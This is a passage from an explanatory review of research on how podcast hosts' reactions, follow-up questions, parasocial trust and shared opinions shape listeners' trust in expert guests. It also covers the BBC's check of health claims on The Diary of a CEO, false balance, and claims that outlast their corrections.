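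If the result is right, a podcast host may have more influence than the interviewer in the films, because regular listeners have chosen the host and probably respect that person more than the students respected a stranger they couldn't hear. Tikochinski and Babad point out that audiences want interviewers they can respect, but the more they respect an interviewer, the more easily that interviewer's preferences can bias them.

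### Can viewers learn to ignore the interviewer?

The researchers tested two remedies, the media course and a simple instruction. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Babad and Tikochinski say they told viewers to try to be objective and to ignore the interviewer's behaviour when rating the guest. Babad and Peer found that the instruction removed the media bias effect and even reversed it.

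A reversal means some viewers overcorrected. They may have guessed what the researchers were studying, or rated the guest lower because they thought the friendly interviewer had been too generous. A podcast listener would also have to remember the advice at the right moment, without a researcher's reminder.

The course looks more practical because its effect might last, but the students were not randomly assigned to it, and those who chose it may already have been more critical of the media. School officials said that nearly all students would take the course eventually, which would make the groups more alike, but the researchers had no data to confirm this. The course also did not stop students who liked the guest from rating him higher on everything else. The correlation was 0.56 among students on the course and 0.50 among the others. A listener trained to discount the host's enthusiasm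 might therefore still believe the chemist because the chemist is charming.

Listeners can discount a host's bias only if they notice it, which is easier on a panel. Clayman (2002) explains in *Dilemmas of Neutralism* that an audience watching an interviewer question several people in turn can compare how the interviewer treats them and look for favouritism. The viewers in Babad's experiments couldn't make this comparison because they didn't know the other film existed. People who hear only the chemist's episode can't make it either, so they can't tell whether the host admires this guest in particular or is equally warm to everyone.

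The experiments are also limited in other ways. Most of the viewers were students. They watched a political interview, where they may expect the interviewer to take sides, and they judged almost entirely from faces, gestures and sometimes tone of voice. Podcast listeners can follow the words, so the host's manner should influence them less. But listeners who understand the words and still can't judge a claim about chemistry may look to the host's reaction for help.

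Audio podcasts also differ because listeners can't see the host's face. The host's effect on opinions of the guest was nearly the same for viewers who heard the Hebrew and for Israelis who watched without sound, so the pictures alone were enough to produce it. None of the experiments used sound alone, so they don't show how much a laugh or a doubtful "hmm" would affect listeners.

### How follow-up questions make a guest seem more honest

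Even a friendly host may ask a guest to explain a claim further. Researchers have repeatedly found that such questions don't make people better at detecting lies, and that they make the person answering seem more honest, whether or not that person is telling the truth. Levine and McCornack named this the probing effect in 2001, in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect*. People who only watch the questioning show it too.

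The usual explanation was that people who are asked follow-up questions realise that someone may suspect them, and then act in ways that look more honest. Levine and McCornack doubted this because, in earlier experiments, people who were asked follow-up questions tended to pause more and make more speech errors, which observers usually take as signs of lying. The dispute was already several years old, and supporters of the usual explanation had defended it in *Behavioral adaptation in deceptive transactions fact or fiction* (1996), a reply to the two researchers.

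To test the explanation, Levine and McCornack filmed 17 students discussing their answers to an attitude questionnaire. Each student had to defend two answers they had given and two that the researchers had changed to something quite different. After every answer, the interviewer asked the student to say a little more. The researchers then chose eight of these students, all discussing the same item, four lying and four telling the truth.

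The interviewer was never on screen, so the researchers could change the questions without affecting anything the students did. In one tape the follow-up question was neutral, in another it was supportive, in a third the interviewer openly doubted the answer, and in a fourth the question was cut. Another 337 people each watched one tape and judged whether the students were being honest.

Viewers thought the students were more honest after seeing them asked a follow-up question. The students' words and behaviour were the same on every tape, so a change in their behaviour could not explain the difference. The results also did not fit the idea that questioning makes viewers more confident in their judgment and therefore more trusting. Levine and McCornack ran two further experiments, with 136 and 143 people. The first gave ambiguous results, but the second suggested that viewers use a mental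 shortcut, treating the fact that someone was questioned as a sign of honesty.

The shortcut has some basis, because people who know they will have to explain themselves have a reason to be careful, and a liar may sometimes contradict an earlier answer. But a question is a useful test only if a false expert would find it harder to answer than a real one.

A good answer is stronger evidence of expertise when the host's question is harder for a false expert to answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose again that 40% of the guests introduced as experts really are experts. If the host says only "Tell me more about that", perhaps 95% of the real experts and 90% of the false ones will answer satisfactorily, so a satisfactory answer raises the chance that the guest is a real expert from 40% to just 41%. If the host instead reads out a published objection, suppose 80% of the real experts but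 only 40% of the false ones give a relevant reply. A relevant reply then raises the chance to 57%. A listener who finds both exchanges equally reassuring gives far too much weight to the first.

The chemist said that most toxicologists privately agree. If the host asks, "Really? How do you know?", the chemist might say that toxicologists admit it over dinner at conferences. Because the host asked a sensible question and got an answer, many listeners will probably feel that someone has checked the claim, even though the answer is another claim they can't check.

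Viewers in the experiment judged only the honesty of strangers who were lying about their own attitudes. If the chemist sincerely believes a mistaken figure, the listener needs to judge competence instead. Follow-up questions might make a guest seem more competent if they give a fluent speaker more chances to supply details, but Levine and McCornack did not test this.

Better questions may not be enough if the host can't judge the answers. *A suggestion for Freakonomics and Sean Carroll interview Nick Brown* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, considers what would happen if podcast hosts pressed guests who habitually stretch the evidence. The blogger expects that such guests would cite other studies rather than concede, and the host would then have to judge those studies too. They might also get angry and ruin the interview. A non-specialist host can at least ask for the name of the study,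 so that someone else can look at it later. But if the guest cites research and the host moves on, the audience may well conclude that the guest won. The BBC's investigation of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* raised the related problem of hosts who don't challenge guests at all.

### Hosts who feel like friends

People who have listened to a host for years may feel that they know the host. Researchers call this one-sided sense of friendship with a media figure a parasocial relationship. In *Voices of Authority?!*, a review of podcast research, Hebbel-Seeger (2026) concludes that listeners' trust in a podcast depends above all on its host. The sense of friendship grows as hosts speak directly to listeners and talk about their own lives, and as listening becomes routine. Headphones can add to the feeling that the host is present.

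Hebbel-Seeger describes a study of more than 12,000 listener reviews, which found that reviewers consistently expressed closeness to hosts and trust in them. People who write reviews are probably more attached to a show than occasional listeners are, so the study may overestimate how common these feelings are.

In *One of Us*, Maloney Yorganci and McMurtry (2024) interviewed 10 podcast users about why their favourite hosts, who were stand-up comedians, seemed authentic. Being ordinary and similar to the listener helped a host feel like a friend, while spontaneity, confessions and imperfections made listeners feel they really knew the host. The sample is too small to show how common these reactions are, but they help explain why a lack of expertise need not harm a host. For example, a former sports presenter who admits to failing chemistry at school may become more likeable and more trusted.

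This seems to conflict with Tikochinski and Babad's finding that viewers followed an interviewer only if they saw the interviewer as an authority. But the study's authority score measured impressions such as confidence and trustworthiness, not specialist knowledge. A listener may think the host knows nothing about plastic but is a good judge of people. If the host then seems impressed by the chemist, the listener could take that as evidence that the chemist is honest. It would be weak evidence, because the host may have met the chemist only an hour earlier.

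A small experiment gives some reason to doubt that human imperfection is essential to trust. Hebbel-Seeger played the same AI-generated podcast to 60 people and told some of them that AI had made it, while the others believed the hosts were human. Those who knew felt less need to check the facts. They also tended to rate the hosts as more trustworthy and knowledgeable, though this difference could easily be due to chance. The participants were highly educated and comfortable with AI. They heard only one recording, so they had no time to form the kind of attachment that builds up over months.

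Nobody seems to have tested directly whether trust in a podcast host passes to a technical expert they interview. A suitable experiment would keep the expert's answers the same, vary whether the host sounded warm, neutral or sceptical, and compare regular listeners with people new to the show. The nearest study, the *Science Friday* experiment that USC Today described, varied the sound quality rather than the host. It is reasonable to guess that a favourite host's approval helps a guest, but there is no good estimate of how much.

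### Does a tough host lose the audience's trust?

Hosts also differ in how hard they press their guests. Vraga, Edgerly and colleagues (2012) tested three hosting styles with 477 American students in *The Correspondent, the Comic, and the Combatant*. Professional actors played a talk show host and two experts discussing cap and trade, a policy that limits pollution and lets companies trade pollution permits. The researchers chose this subject because few people knew much about it, so most students would not already have firm opinions.

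The correspondent asked for more information and calmly restated what the guests had said. The comic joked about their answers, and the combatant attacked weak points in their positions. For example, when a guest wanted companies to help fight global warming, the combatant objected that the guest had just called those companies incompetent. Every version contained the same facts and lasted about four minutes. The table shows average ratings on eleven-point scales.

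| Rating | Correspondent | Comic | Combatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the host | 6.03 | 5.48 | 3.33 |
| Credibility of the programme | 5.46 | 5.01 | 4.38 |
| Informative programme | 4.51 | 3.96 | 3.83 |
| Likeable host | 5.25 | 4.54 | 3.60 |

The combatant host lost a lot of credibility, partly because of how Vraga and colleagues measured it. They asked about the host's fairness, reasonableness and open-mindedness, and an aggressive host is almost bound to score badly on these. The lower ratings for the whole programme are more informative, since its facts had not changed. Aggression also did not make the programme significantly more entertaining. The students were more willing to watch the correspondent again, but their average willingness was still only 2.84, compared with 1.93 for the combatant and 1.92 for the comic.

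These results give hosts a reason to avoid confrontation. But the students watched an unfamiliar host only once, and real combative hosts can attract loyal audiences who enjoy the style. The students' age may matter too, although the researchers thought older adults, who are more used to traditional journalism, might also prefer the correspondent.

The study did not report what students thought of the two experts, so it can't show whether the combatant's attacks harmed the experts' reputations. If viewers take cues only from interviewers they respect, a combatant's hostility might hurt a guest less than a respected correspondent's mild doubt. The correspondent's habit of restating answers could also help a guest. When a trusted host turns a long technical answer into one clear sentence, listeners may think the host accepts the claim, even if the host meant only to make it easier to follow.

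### When hostility helps the guest

A hostile interviewer harmed the guest in Babad's films, but other research has found that hostility can help. Grady College's *5 ways politicians benefit from really hostile media interviews* (2025) describes three experiments by David Clementson and Wenqing Zhao at the University of Georgia. In the first, an interviewer accused a politician of deceptively dodging a question. The accusation made the politician's supporters trust the politician more when the interviewer worked for an outlet with opposing politics.

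In the second experiment, a CNN presenter accused a Republican politician of deception during an interview, and viewers who already distrusted the media responded favourably to the politician. In the third, a liberal Democrat appeared on Fox News, and viewers from both parties trusted the politician more when they thought the interviewer was more hostile.

The difference from Babad's results probably comes largely from what viewers knew about the people on screen. Babad's viewers had never seen the interviewer before and couldn't understand the argument, so they might well have taken an unexplained frown as a sign that the guest had done something to deserve it. Viewers who see a Democrat interviewed on Fox News can instead assume that the interviewer dislikes Democrats, and blame the hostility on the interviewer without thinking less of the guest.

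Babad and Peer's experiments partly support this account. The hostile interviewer did no damage when viewers thought the guest shared their politics, and more damage when they thought he was on the other side. The finding about authority also fits, since viewers who distrust an outlet are unlikely to follow its interviewer's lead. But in Babad and Peer's study, shared politics only protected the guest from harm, whereas Clementson and Zhao found a gain. Clementson and Zhao's interviewers verbally accused the guest of deception, which may have given supporters something specific to resent.

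Viewers from both parties trusted the Democrat more when they thought the Fox News interviewer was hostile. This result is harder to explain because it depends on how hostile the interviewer seemed to each viewer. People who already like a guest may be quicker to see hostility in the questions, so some of the trust could have existed before they saw the interviewer as hostile. *Journalistic challenges to a politician's race-related policies*, another experiment on adversarial interviewing, also found that viewers' existing attitudes strongly affected how they saw the journalist and the politician.

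A guest's behaviour can turn an interviewer's hostility into an advantage. In another experiment, Babad and Peer inserted a short clip in which the guest relaxed and beamed, and the media bias effect reversed. According to Tikochinski and Babad, he was talking about his granddaughters. A guest who stays cheerful in front of a scowling interviewer may make the interviewer look unreasonable, and a well-prepared guest could do this on purpose.

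Clementson and Zhao studied politicians, who have supporters before the interview begins. An unknown chemist has none, so an aggressive host might only lower the audience's opinion of the chemist, as in Babad's films. But a scientist who has become known for one side of a public dispute is more like a politician. If the chemist went on a programme sponsored by a bottled water company and the host became hostile, people who already worried about plastic could take this as a sign that the company had something to hide. Listeners with no opinion might conclude that the chemist was unreliable.

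## Does agreement with the guest outweigh credentials?

Many listeners have an opinion before the interview starts. Someone who already worries about plastic will probably find the chemist easier to believe than someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated, although both hear the same introduction and interview. On abortion, one of the most divisive subjects in American politics, a shared opinion can raise trust in a supposed expert about as much as a medical degree and years of research. It is less clear how far this applies to technical questions. A listener with good grounds for an opinion may also have some reason to trust people who share it.

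### A physician and a mechanical engineer

The most direct evidence comes from the third experiment by Güngör and colleagues. They ran it in May 2025 and analysed answers from 1,776 adults, roughly half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Each person read a Wikipedia-style page about an invented researcher who had written a bestselling book on abortion. In one version, the researcher had studied medicine, started research straight after graduating and written two earlier books. In the other, the researcher had studied mechanical engineering, worked at a consulting company for ten years and taken up the subject only three years before the bestseller. Some pages also identified the researcher as pro-choice or pro-life, while others described the researcher's home and spouse instead.

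Participants then rated trust on the same four measures as in the earlier experiment with biographies. The table shows averages for four of the six combinations.

| Researcher | Researcher's view | Average trust (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Shared | 5.05 |
| Physician | Not stated | 4.92 |
| Physician | Opposed | 4.01 |
| Engineer | Not stated | 3.98 |

People trusted an engineer who agreed with them about as much as a physician whose views they didn't know. They trusted a physician who disagreed with them a point less than the engineer who agreed, and no more than an engineer whose views they didn't know.

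The researchers measured each effect with generalised eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains. It was 0.195 for the views of the researcher being rated and 0.075 for expertise, so views mattered more than twice as much. But the figure for views covers the full range from opposed to shared. Participants' trust in the engineer was 1.07 points higher when the engineer shared their view than when the engineer stated none. When neither the physician nor the engineer stated a view, participants trusted the physician 0.94 points more. So agreement raised trust about as much as good qualifications did, and disagreement lowered it by about the same amount.

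Participants did consider qualifications. The physician's advantage was about the same whether the researcher agreed with them, disagreed or said nothing. People with strong convictions about abortion gave qualifications as much weight as anyone else, but they gave more weight to agreement. Pro-life and pro-choice participants were equally biased toward researchers who agreed with them. When the page left out the researcher's views, participants were no more likely to guess that a physician was on their side, so they seem to have valued the medical training for itself.

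Participants in the first of the three studies had not rated an expert's politics as especially relevant, perhaps because they did not notice its influence or did not want to admit it. Güngör and colleagues suggest that some people might also describe this influence in more acceptable terms, for example by saying that a like-minded expert has a better moral character and is less likely to deceive them.

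### How agreement improves a guest's background

Agreeing with the researcher also led participants to think that the researcher had studied the subject for longer and had more relevant academic training, even though a person's opinion about abortion doesn't affect how relevant a degree in mechanical engineering is to it. The earlier biographies produced the same spillover, but it started from a credential instead of an opinion.

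In UC Irvine's *Why we choose the wrong expert on purpose*, Güngör explains that people exaggerate an expert's credentials because they know what a good expert should look like. Someone who thought credentials were worthless would have no need to exaggerate them.

The exaggeration was fairly small. The effects on ratings of the researcher's background ranged from 0.014 to 0.050, compared with 0.195 for trust, so most of the extra trust probably didn't depend on misjudging the researcher's CV. Participants also rated trust before background, so they may have inflated the background to justify a decision they had already made.

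### Like-minded advisers on an unrelated task

*Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) tested whether political agreement with someone affects how much people trust them to sort shapes. People might reasonably use a person's view on abortion to judge how well that person understands abortion, but it should have no bearing on how well they sort shapes.

In one study, 97 Americans decided whether coloured shapes were "blaps", a category the researchers had made up. They also saw answers from four advisers, who were presented as earlier participants but were computer programs. Two advisers were right about the shapes 80% of the time, and the other two were right half the time, no better than guessing. In each pair, one adviser agreed with the participant on 80% of political statements and the other on 20%.

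Participants watched each adviser classify 20 shapes and learned each time whether the answer was right. They then classified 120 new shapes, and for each one they could choose one of two advisers and see that adviser's answer. They expected a bonus based on their performance, which gave them a reason to pick the more accurate adviser. Marks and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 101 people. Participants with no preference would have chosen each adviser 25% of the time.

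| Adviser | Chosen, first experiment | Chosen, second experiment | Rated competence (out of 100), first | Rated competence, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded and accurate | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 |
| Like-minded but guessing | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 |
| Opposed but accurate | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 |
| Opposed and guessing | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 |

In the first experiment, participants consulted the like-minded guesser more often than the accurate adviser with opposing politics. In the second, the gap between these two was small enough to be due to chance. But in both experiments, participants preferred like-minded advisers overall and rated the like-minded guesser as more competent at the shapes than the accurate opponent. When the like-minded guesser contradicted them in the first experiment, they changed their answer 57% of the time, almost as often as for the accurate opponent (58%).

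The experiment may exaggerate how common this is. Marks and colleagues excluded people who could not say which advisers were most similar to them politically, which removed more than a third of the first group and nearly half of the second. They did not require anyone to know which advisers were accurate. Everyone who remained had therefore noticed the advisers' politics, but some may have missed the evidence about accuracy.

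The result still matters for long interviews, because a guest who talks for two hours has plenty of time to mention politics. If the chemist criticises a president while discussing food regulation, some listeners may change their minds about the chemistry.

### Do audiences reject experts or choose congenial ones?

Güngör and colleagues think that people want experts but prefer ones who agree with them, which they call a demand for congenial expertise. They favor this explanation over the possibility that people who trust an engineer over a physician don't care about expertise.

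Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, described scientists with excellent credentials and varied only the position each one took on climate change, nuclear waste disposal or the effects of letting people carry concealed handguns. People were more willing to count a scientist as an expert when that position fitted their own values. If people on both sides count experts in this way, each side can sincerely believe that most experts support it.

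This theory also predicted that telling people about a scientific consensus would only drive the two sides further apart. According to van der Linden (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, that prediction has largely failed. People's values may affect whom they regard as an expert without making them ignore reports of what most specialists think.

Populists are a useful test because populism sets ordinary people against a corrupt elite, and experts are easy to count among that elite. For *Do Populists Listen to Expertise?*, Peresman, Larsen and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 7,500 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Denmark and the Czech Republic, and compared the most and least populist quarters. Of the populists, 62% trusted scientists, compared with 87% of the non-populists. Only 4% of the populists trusted politicians. Only slightly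 more populists (18%) than non-populists (14%) thought it acceptable for individuals to ignore scientific experts.

The researchers then gave everyone expert advice on four subjects: climate policy, immigration, treatment for a child who identifies as transgender, and whether to give birth at home or in hospital. The advice took one side or the other and came with a strong or a weak argument. On a five-point scale, people with the highest possible populism score were 0.44 points less willing to accept the advice than people with the lowest. But a strong argument raised acceptance by about 0.22 points, as much for populists as for everyone else.

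Populists were also more likely to suspect the advice of political bias, and this suspicion statistically accounted for about 97% of the link between populism and rejecting advice. The suspicion may not have caused the rejection, because people could have decided to reject the advice first and then called it biased. Still, the pattern looks more like distrust of particular advisers than contempt for expertise.

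Across the whole sample, people's existing opinions on the four subjects strongly predicted whether they accepted the advice and whether they thought it was biased. This fits the idea of congenial expertise. But participants could not choose between experts, so Peresman and colleagues could only suggest that populists may trust other experts more.

Croce and Marsili, in *Misplaced trust in expertise*, also argue that many people who believe debunked claims still trust experts, but the wrong ones. In their experience, people who repeat false claims about COVID vaccines often cite figures such as Robert Malone or the 2008 Nobel laureate Luc Montagnier. They call these figures rogue experts, people with real competence who keep making claims in their own field without adequate evidence.

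An expert can be wrong without being a rogue expert. In the 1870s the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported straight lines on the surface of Mars. The lines were an illusion, but his claim was reasonable given the telescopes of the time. Percival Lowell later announced that they were strips of vegetation along irrigation ditches dug by intelligent aliens, a claim that trained astronomers recognised as unwarranted even then.

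Audiences often don't have to choose between agreement and credentials, because some experts disagree with the consensus in their own field. A listener who wants to hear that vaccines are dangerous can find a vaccine scientist who says so, instead of relying on an engineer.

Expert shopping is choosing experts because they say what one wants to hear, whatever the evidence about their reliability. Contessa (2022), in *Shopping for Experts*, distinguishes wishful shoppers, who want the truth but ignore evidence about the expert, from cynical shoppers, who don't care whether the expert is right. A patient who turns to a homeopath for fear of side effects is a wishful shopper, while a lawyer looking for a helpful expert witness may be a cynical one.

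Wishful shopping for experts is easiest when nothing exposes the mistake. The patient will probably notice if the illness doesn't improve. But when the US Congress cut taxes under George W. Bush, supporters said growth would make up for the lost revenue and opponents said it wouldn't, and long afterwards both sides could still find economists who agreed with them. The chemist's listeners are more like the two sides of the tax debate than the patient, because someone who buys a filter and stays healthy can't tell whether the filter helped.

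Contessa describes assisted expert shopping, in which a politician or a media organisation picks agreeable experts on other people's behalf. A podcast listener may pick a host whose guests they usually agree with, rather than picking the guests themselves, and may think those guests represent the whole range of expert opinion.

Croce and Marsili caution that expert shopping explains only some misplaced trust. A listener with no prior opinion can also believe a rogue expert simply because the expert has good credentials. They think such a listener deserves more blame the easier the warning signs are to find.

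### Is it reasonable to trust people who agree with you?

Listeners can reasonably use what they already know to judge a guest. Someone who knows that vaccines don't contain tracking devices should think less of a guest who says they do. By the same reasoning, a guest who is right about things the listener already knows deserves a little more trust on the rest.

An invented example shows how much more. As before, suppose that 40% of the guests whom hosts introduce as experts are real experts. Real experts answer a certain yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and false experts 50%. A listener is 90% sure, from good independent evidence, that the answer is yes.

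A real expert will then say yes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because the expert may be right when the answer is yes or wrong when it is no. A false expert will say yes with probability 0.5. The chance that the guest is a real expert therefore rises from 40% to 52% if the guest says yes, and falls to 19% if the guest says no. For a listener who began with no idea of the answer, the chance would stay at 40% either way.

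The calculation works only if the listener's 90% confidence is justified. Someone who is equally sure for bad reasons will reason the same way and end up trusting the wrong guests. When an audience is evenly split over a factual question, the two halves can't both be right 90% of the time. The listener's evidence must also be independent of the guest. If it came from another podcast whose guest was repeating the chemist's book, the chemist's agreement with the listener is no evidence that the chemist is reliable.

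Contessa considers a different defence, based on values, which adapts the philosopher Regina Rini's idea about political news shared on social media. Experts who advise on policy have to make value judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable, and those who share a listener's politics are more likely to make them as the listener would. Contessa replies that even if trusting these experts is reasonable for each person, it is bad for democracy, because voters who trust only their own side's experts will have no common facts to argue about. This is a serious worry about the consequences, but it doesn't show that the individual listener has made a mistake.

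Some of the experimental results fit the first defence. In the abortion experiment, people who were more confident in their views gave more weight to agreement, as they should if their confidence was justified. Marks and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people judged financial assets and saw someone else's judgments. They thought better of the other person's ability when the two agreed, even before learning how the asset had done, which is sensible for anyone whose own judgment is better than chance.

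But after learning the results, the same people gave others a lot of credit for correct judgments they had agreed with and barely any for those they had disagreed with. Neither defence explains this, because by then they knew who had been right, and their own guesses no longer mattered.

Participants' judgments in the shape experiments are just as hard to defend. Even if sound political views are a slight sign of general good sense, participants had much better evidence in the advisers' scores. A score of 16 out of 20 is about 47 times as likely from an adviser who is right 80% of the time as from one who is guessing. Four advisers' scores are difficult to remember, but forgetting them should have made the ratings less certain rather than tilted them towards one political side. Neither defence explains why participants thought an engineering degree was more relevant when the engineer agreed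 with them.

### Moral disputes and technical ones

The abortion experiment is a poor model for many expert interviews, because the public dispute about abortion is mainly a moral one. A physician knows more than an engineer about pregnancy and its risks, but medical training doesn't settle whether abortion is wrong. Fileva (2022), in *What do experts know*, makes the same point about the COVID pandemic. Deciding what to do meant weighing harms against benefits, and epidemiologists have no obvious expertise in that. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* notes that some philosophers doubt there is anything in morality to be an expert about.

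Participants who discounted the physician's training may therefore have been partly right. For one of the four ratings, participants also judged whether they would trust the researcher's opinion on abortion, and it is hard to trust an opinion one rejects. Güngör and colleagues found that views outweighed expertise most clearly in judgments of trustworthiness. The researchers chose abortion because most people already have a position on it. They accept that expertise might outweigh politics on less divisive subjects.

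Political attitudes can affect how people respond to experts even on less political subjects. In Peresman and colleagues' survey, populism reduced acceptance of advice about childbirth in only one of the five countries, but it also reduced acceptance of advice about immigration, a far more political subject, in only one. On climate change, a technical subject that has become political, Kahan and colleagues found that values affected who seemed expert.

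Many technical disputes don't divide along party lines. A listener who has never thought about microplastics has no opinion for the chemist to share, so the chemist's professorship should count for more. By the end of the interview, however, the listener may well have adopted the chemist's opinion. If a toxicologist says on another show a month later that the evidence is thin, the listener may then think the toxicologist less expert for disagreeing. None of these experiments tested whether the first guest has this advantage, but it would follow if people treat new opinions as they treat old ones.

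Technical claims can also contain value judgments. The chemist's claim that exposure to plastic particles is ten times too high combines a measurement with a judgment about how much risk people should accept. A cautious listener has some reason to prefer a cautious chemist's judgment, but their shared caution is not evidence that the chemist measured the exposure correctly.

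## What goes wrong when guests are not vetted, and is exclusion the answer?

Vetting means checking a guest's qualifications, interests and past claims before the interview. A host who skips it leaves listeners to do the checking, and most of them can't. The resulting harm is hard to measure because hardly anyone records what listeners believed before an interview and what they did afterwards. We have better evidence about the false claims some guests make and how audiences misjudge expert opinion. Philosophers disagree about whether keeping such guests off the air is a good remedy.

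### The Diary of a CEO

*The Diary of a CEO* is a British podcast hosted by Steven Bartlett, an entrepreneur with no health background. It began in 2017 with business interviews and later turned increasingly to health. In December 2024, the BBC published *Steven Bartlett sharing harmful health misinformation in Diary of CEO podcast*, which describes how BBC World Service journalists checked health guests' claims.

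The journalists looked at the 23 health-related episodes released between April and November 2024 and picked out 15 that contained potentially harmful claims. They checked the claims with four specialists: a professor of cancer research, a professor who studies public confidence in healthcare, a diabetes adviser to the National Health Service and a surgeon. They counted a claim as harmful if following it as advice could damage someone's health. The 15 episodes contained an average of 14 harmful claims each that went against extensive scientific evidence.

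The journalists chose these 15 episodes because they contained such claims, so that average does not describe all the show's health episodes. If the 15 contained about 210 claims in total and the other eight contained none, the average for all 23 would be about nine, roughly a third lower than the published figure.

Bartlett left many of the claims unchallenged. He did not react when the cancer researcher Thomas Seyfried, who promotes a high-fat, low-carbohydrate diet as a cancer treatment, suggested that radiotherapy and chemotherapy extend patients' lives by only one or two months. The BBC responded with figures showing that cancer survival in the UK has doubled in 50 years. Earlier diagnosis also improves such figures, so they don't measure the effect of treatment alone, but they are hard to reconcile with Seyfried's claim. One of the specialists warned that patients who restrict their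 diet during treatment can become very ill.

In another episode, the doctor Aseem Malhotra said that the Covid vaccine had done society more harm than good, although the World Health Organization's analysis shows that the vaccine saved many lives. Bartlett said at the end that he wanted to present some of the other side, because "the truth is usually somewhere in the middle". This is a poor rule for factual questions, because it implies that guests could move the truth in their own direction by making more extreme claims.

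Both guests stood by what they had said. *Steven Bartlett podcast Diary of CEO sharing harmful health claims* (Ross, 2024) quotes in full a longer reply from Bartlett's production company, Flight Studio. The company said it researched each guest thoroughly and offered them freedom of expression. It called the investigation partial and misleading because the BBC had reviewed fewer than 4% of nearly 400 episodes. It also pointed out that some of the guests had appeared on the BBC.

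The company's percentage is correct, and the investigation can't support any conclusion about the business interviews. But the complaint was about health, and 15 of the 23 health episodes in the period (65%) contained potentially harmful claims. The company's reply did not defend any of those claims.

The BBC journalists also did not report how many accurate claims the guests made, so readers can't tell whether 14 harmful claims were a tenth of an episode's advice or half of it. The blog post *Podcast Pseudoscience* (2024) cites a 2014 study of an American television programme, *The Dr Oz Show*, which found that evidence supported 46% of the programme's recommendations and contradicted 15%. The researchers found no evidence either way for the other 39%. The BBC did not compare the podcast with other podcasts or with its own programmes.

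The journalists also did not measure any change in listeners' beliefs or behaviour. Heidi Larson, the specialist in public confidence, said that such guests lead people to stop treatments that could save their lives. This is plausible, but the BBC report does not describe any listener who did so.

Bartlett had commercial reasons to keep covering health. Monthly views of his YouTube channel rose from 9 million to 15 million after the show turned to the subject, though other factors may have contributed. He had also invested in two nutrition companies, Huel and Zoe, whose founders had been guests on the show. He was not breaking any broadcasting rules, because the UK's media regulator, Ofcom, does not regulate podcasts.

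Public reaction was divided. BusinessCloud quoted a broadcast publicist who said such shows lacked the rigour to challenge their guests, and a media analyst who thought podcasts had aired truths that other media would have ignored. A listener argued that Bartlett wasn't spreading misinformation because he just let guests speak, but this listener overlooked Bartlett's part in choosing the guests and presenting them as leading experts.

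### When two sides sound equal

Bartlett's wish to present the other side is a common defence of inviting dissenters. It can lead to false balance, in which a programme presents two sides as equally supported although specialists mostly back one. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested whether such coverage misleads people who know exactly how many experts are on each side.

*Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) reports a main experiment in which 393 Americans each read one statement about economics and saw how a panel of leading economists had voted on it. The economists largely agreed on two of the four statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. They were divided on the other two, including whether a higher minimum wage would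 make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed).

Some participants saw only the panel's votes, while others also read a short comment from one economist on each side. When the panel largely agreed, people who read the comments thought there was much less agreement than people who saw only the votes. They were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. When the panel was divided, the comments made little difference.

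Koehler found a similar effect with film reviews. In three experiments, participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten films and then estimated its overall score. Those who also read the best and worst reviews distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided them. The effect was modest in the first two experiments (0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations) and larger in the third (0.59), in which participants had to rate each excerpt and so must have read it. In that experiment, people who read the opposing reviews also gave lower estimates of how much critics generally agree, by about 1.1 standard deviations.

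These participants had no strong opinions to defend, and they could see the exact count throughout. Podcast listeners rarely get a count, and they hear a dissenter for two hours instead of reading one sentence. Koehler suggests a more vivid presentation might increase the effect. But he measured what people thought the experts believed, and listeners can misjudge that without changing their own minds. He also tested no scientific questions.

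Koehler describes experiments by Graham Dixon, Christopher Clarke and colleagues on the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Readers thought experts were less certain and more divided when a newspaper article gave both sides than when it gave only the dominant view. Two other studies had mixed results, and in one of them a comment from a dissenting expert had no reliable effect.

The usual remedy is to tell the audience where most specialists stand. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes a study in which readers gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that emphasised the expert consensus. Koehler's results suggest that such a statement reduces the problem but does not remove it.

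Most long podcast interviews have a different fault, which is that they lack balance because there is only one guest. If the host of the microplastics interview invited a sceptical toxicologist the following week, listeners to both episodes would hear two confident specialists for two hours each. They might conclude that the field was evenly split, whatever the real division. Listeners who heard only one episode might not realise there was any serious disagreement.

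### Claims that outlast their corrections

A host who discovers a mistake can publish a correction, but people often keep using information they know is wrong. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. The correction worked better when it included a different cause.

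This suggests that a toxicologist who says only that the chemist's figure is unfounded may leave many listeners worried. A better correction would tell them what researchers have measured, or why nobody knows the true figure. On a contested question there may be no replacement for the figure, so the original claim may be especially hard to correct.

People may also remember a claim after they have forgotten why they doubted it. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles from sources the students considered either trustworthy or untrustworthy. At first the trusted sources persuaded more of them. Four weeks later, the difference had largely disappeared, partly because the untrustworthy sources had become more persuasive. Psychologists call this delayed increase in persuasion the sleeper effect.

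The effect was hard to reproduce until 1988, when Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues worked out some of the conditions for it. They found it when people read the message before learning that its source was unreliable, but not when they learned this first. Exposés of podcast guests nearly always come after the interview. If the result carries over to interviews, a host who mentions the filter company at the start protects listeners better than a newspaper that reveals it a month later.

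These experiments used short texts on topics of little personal importance. Listeners who have bought a filter may remember a warning about its seller much better, or may resist it more strongly.

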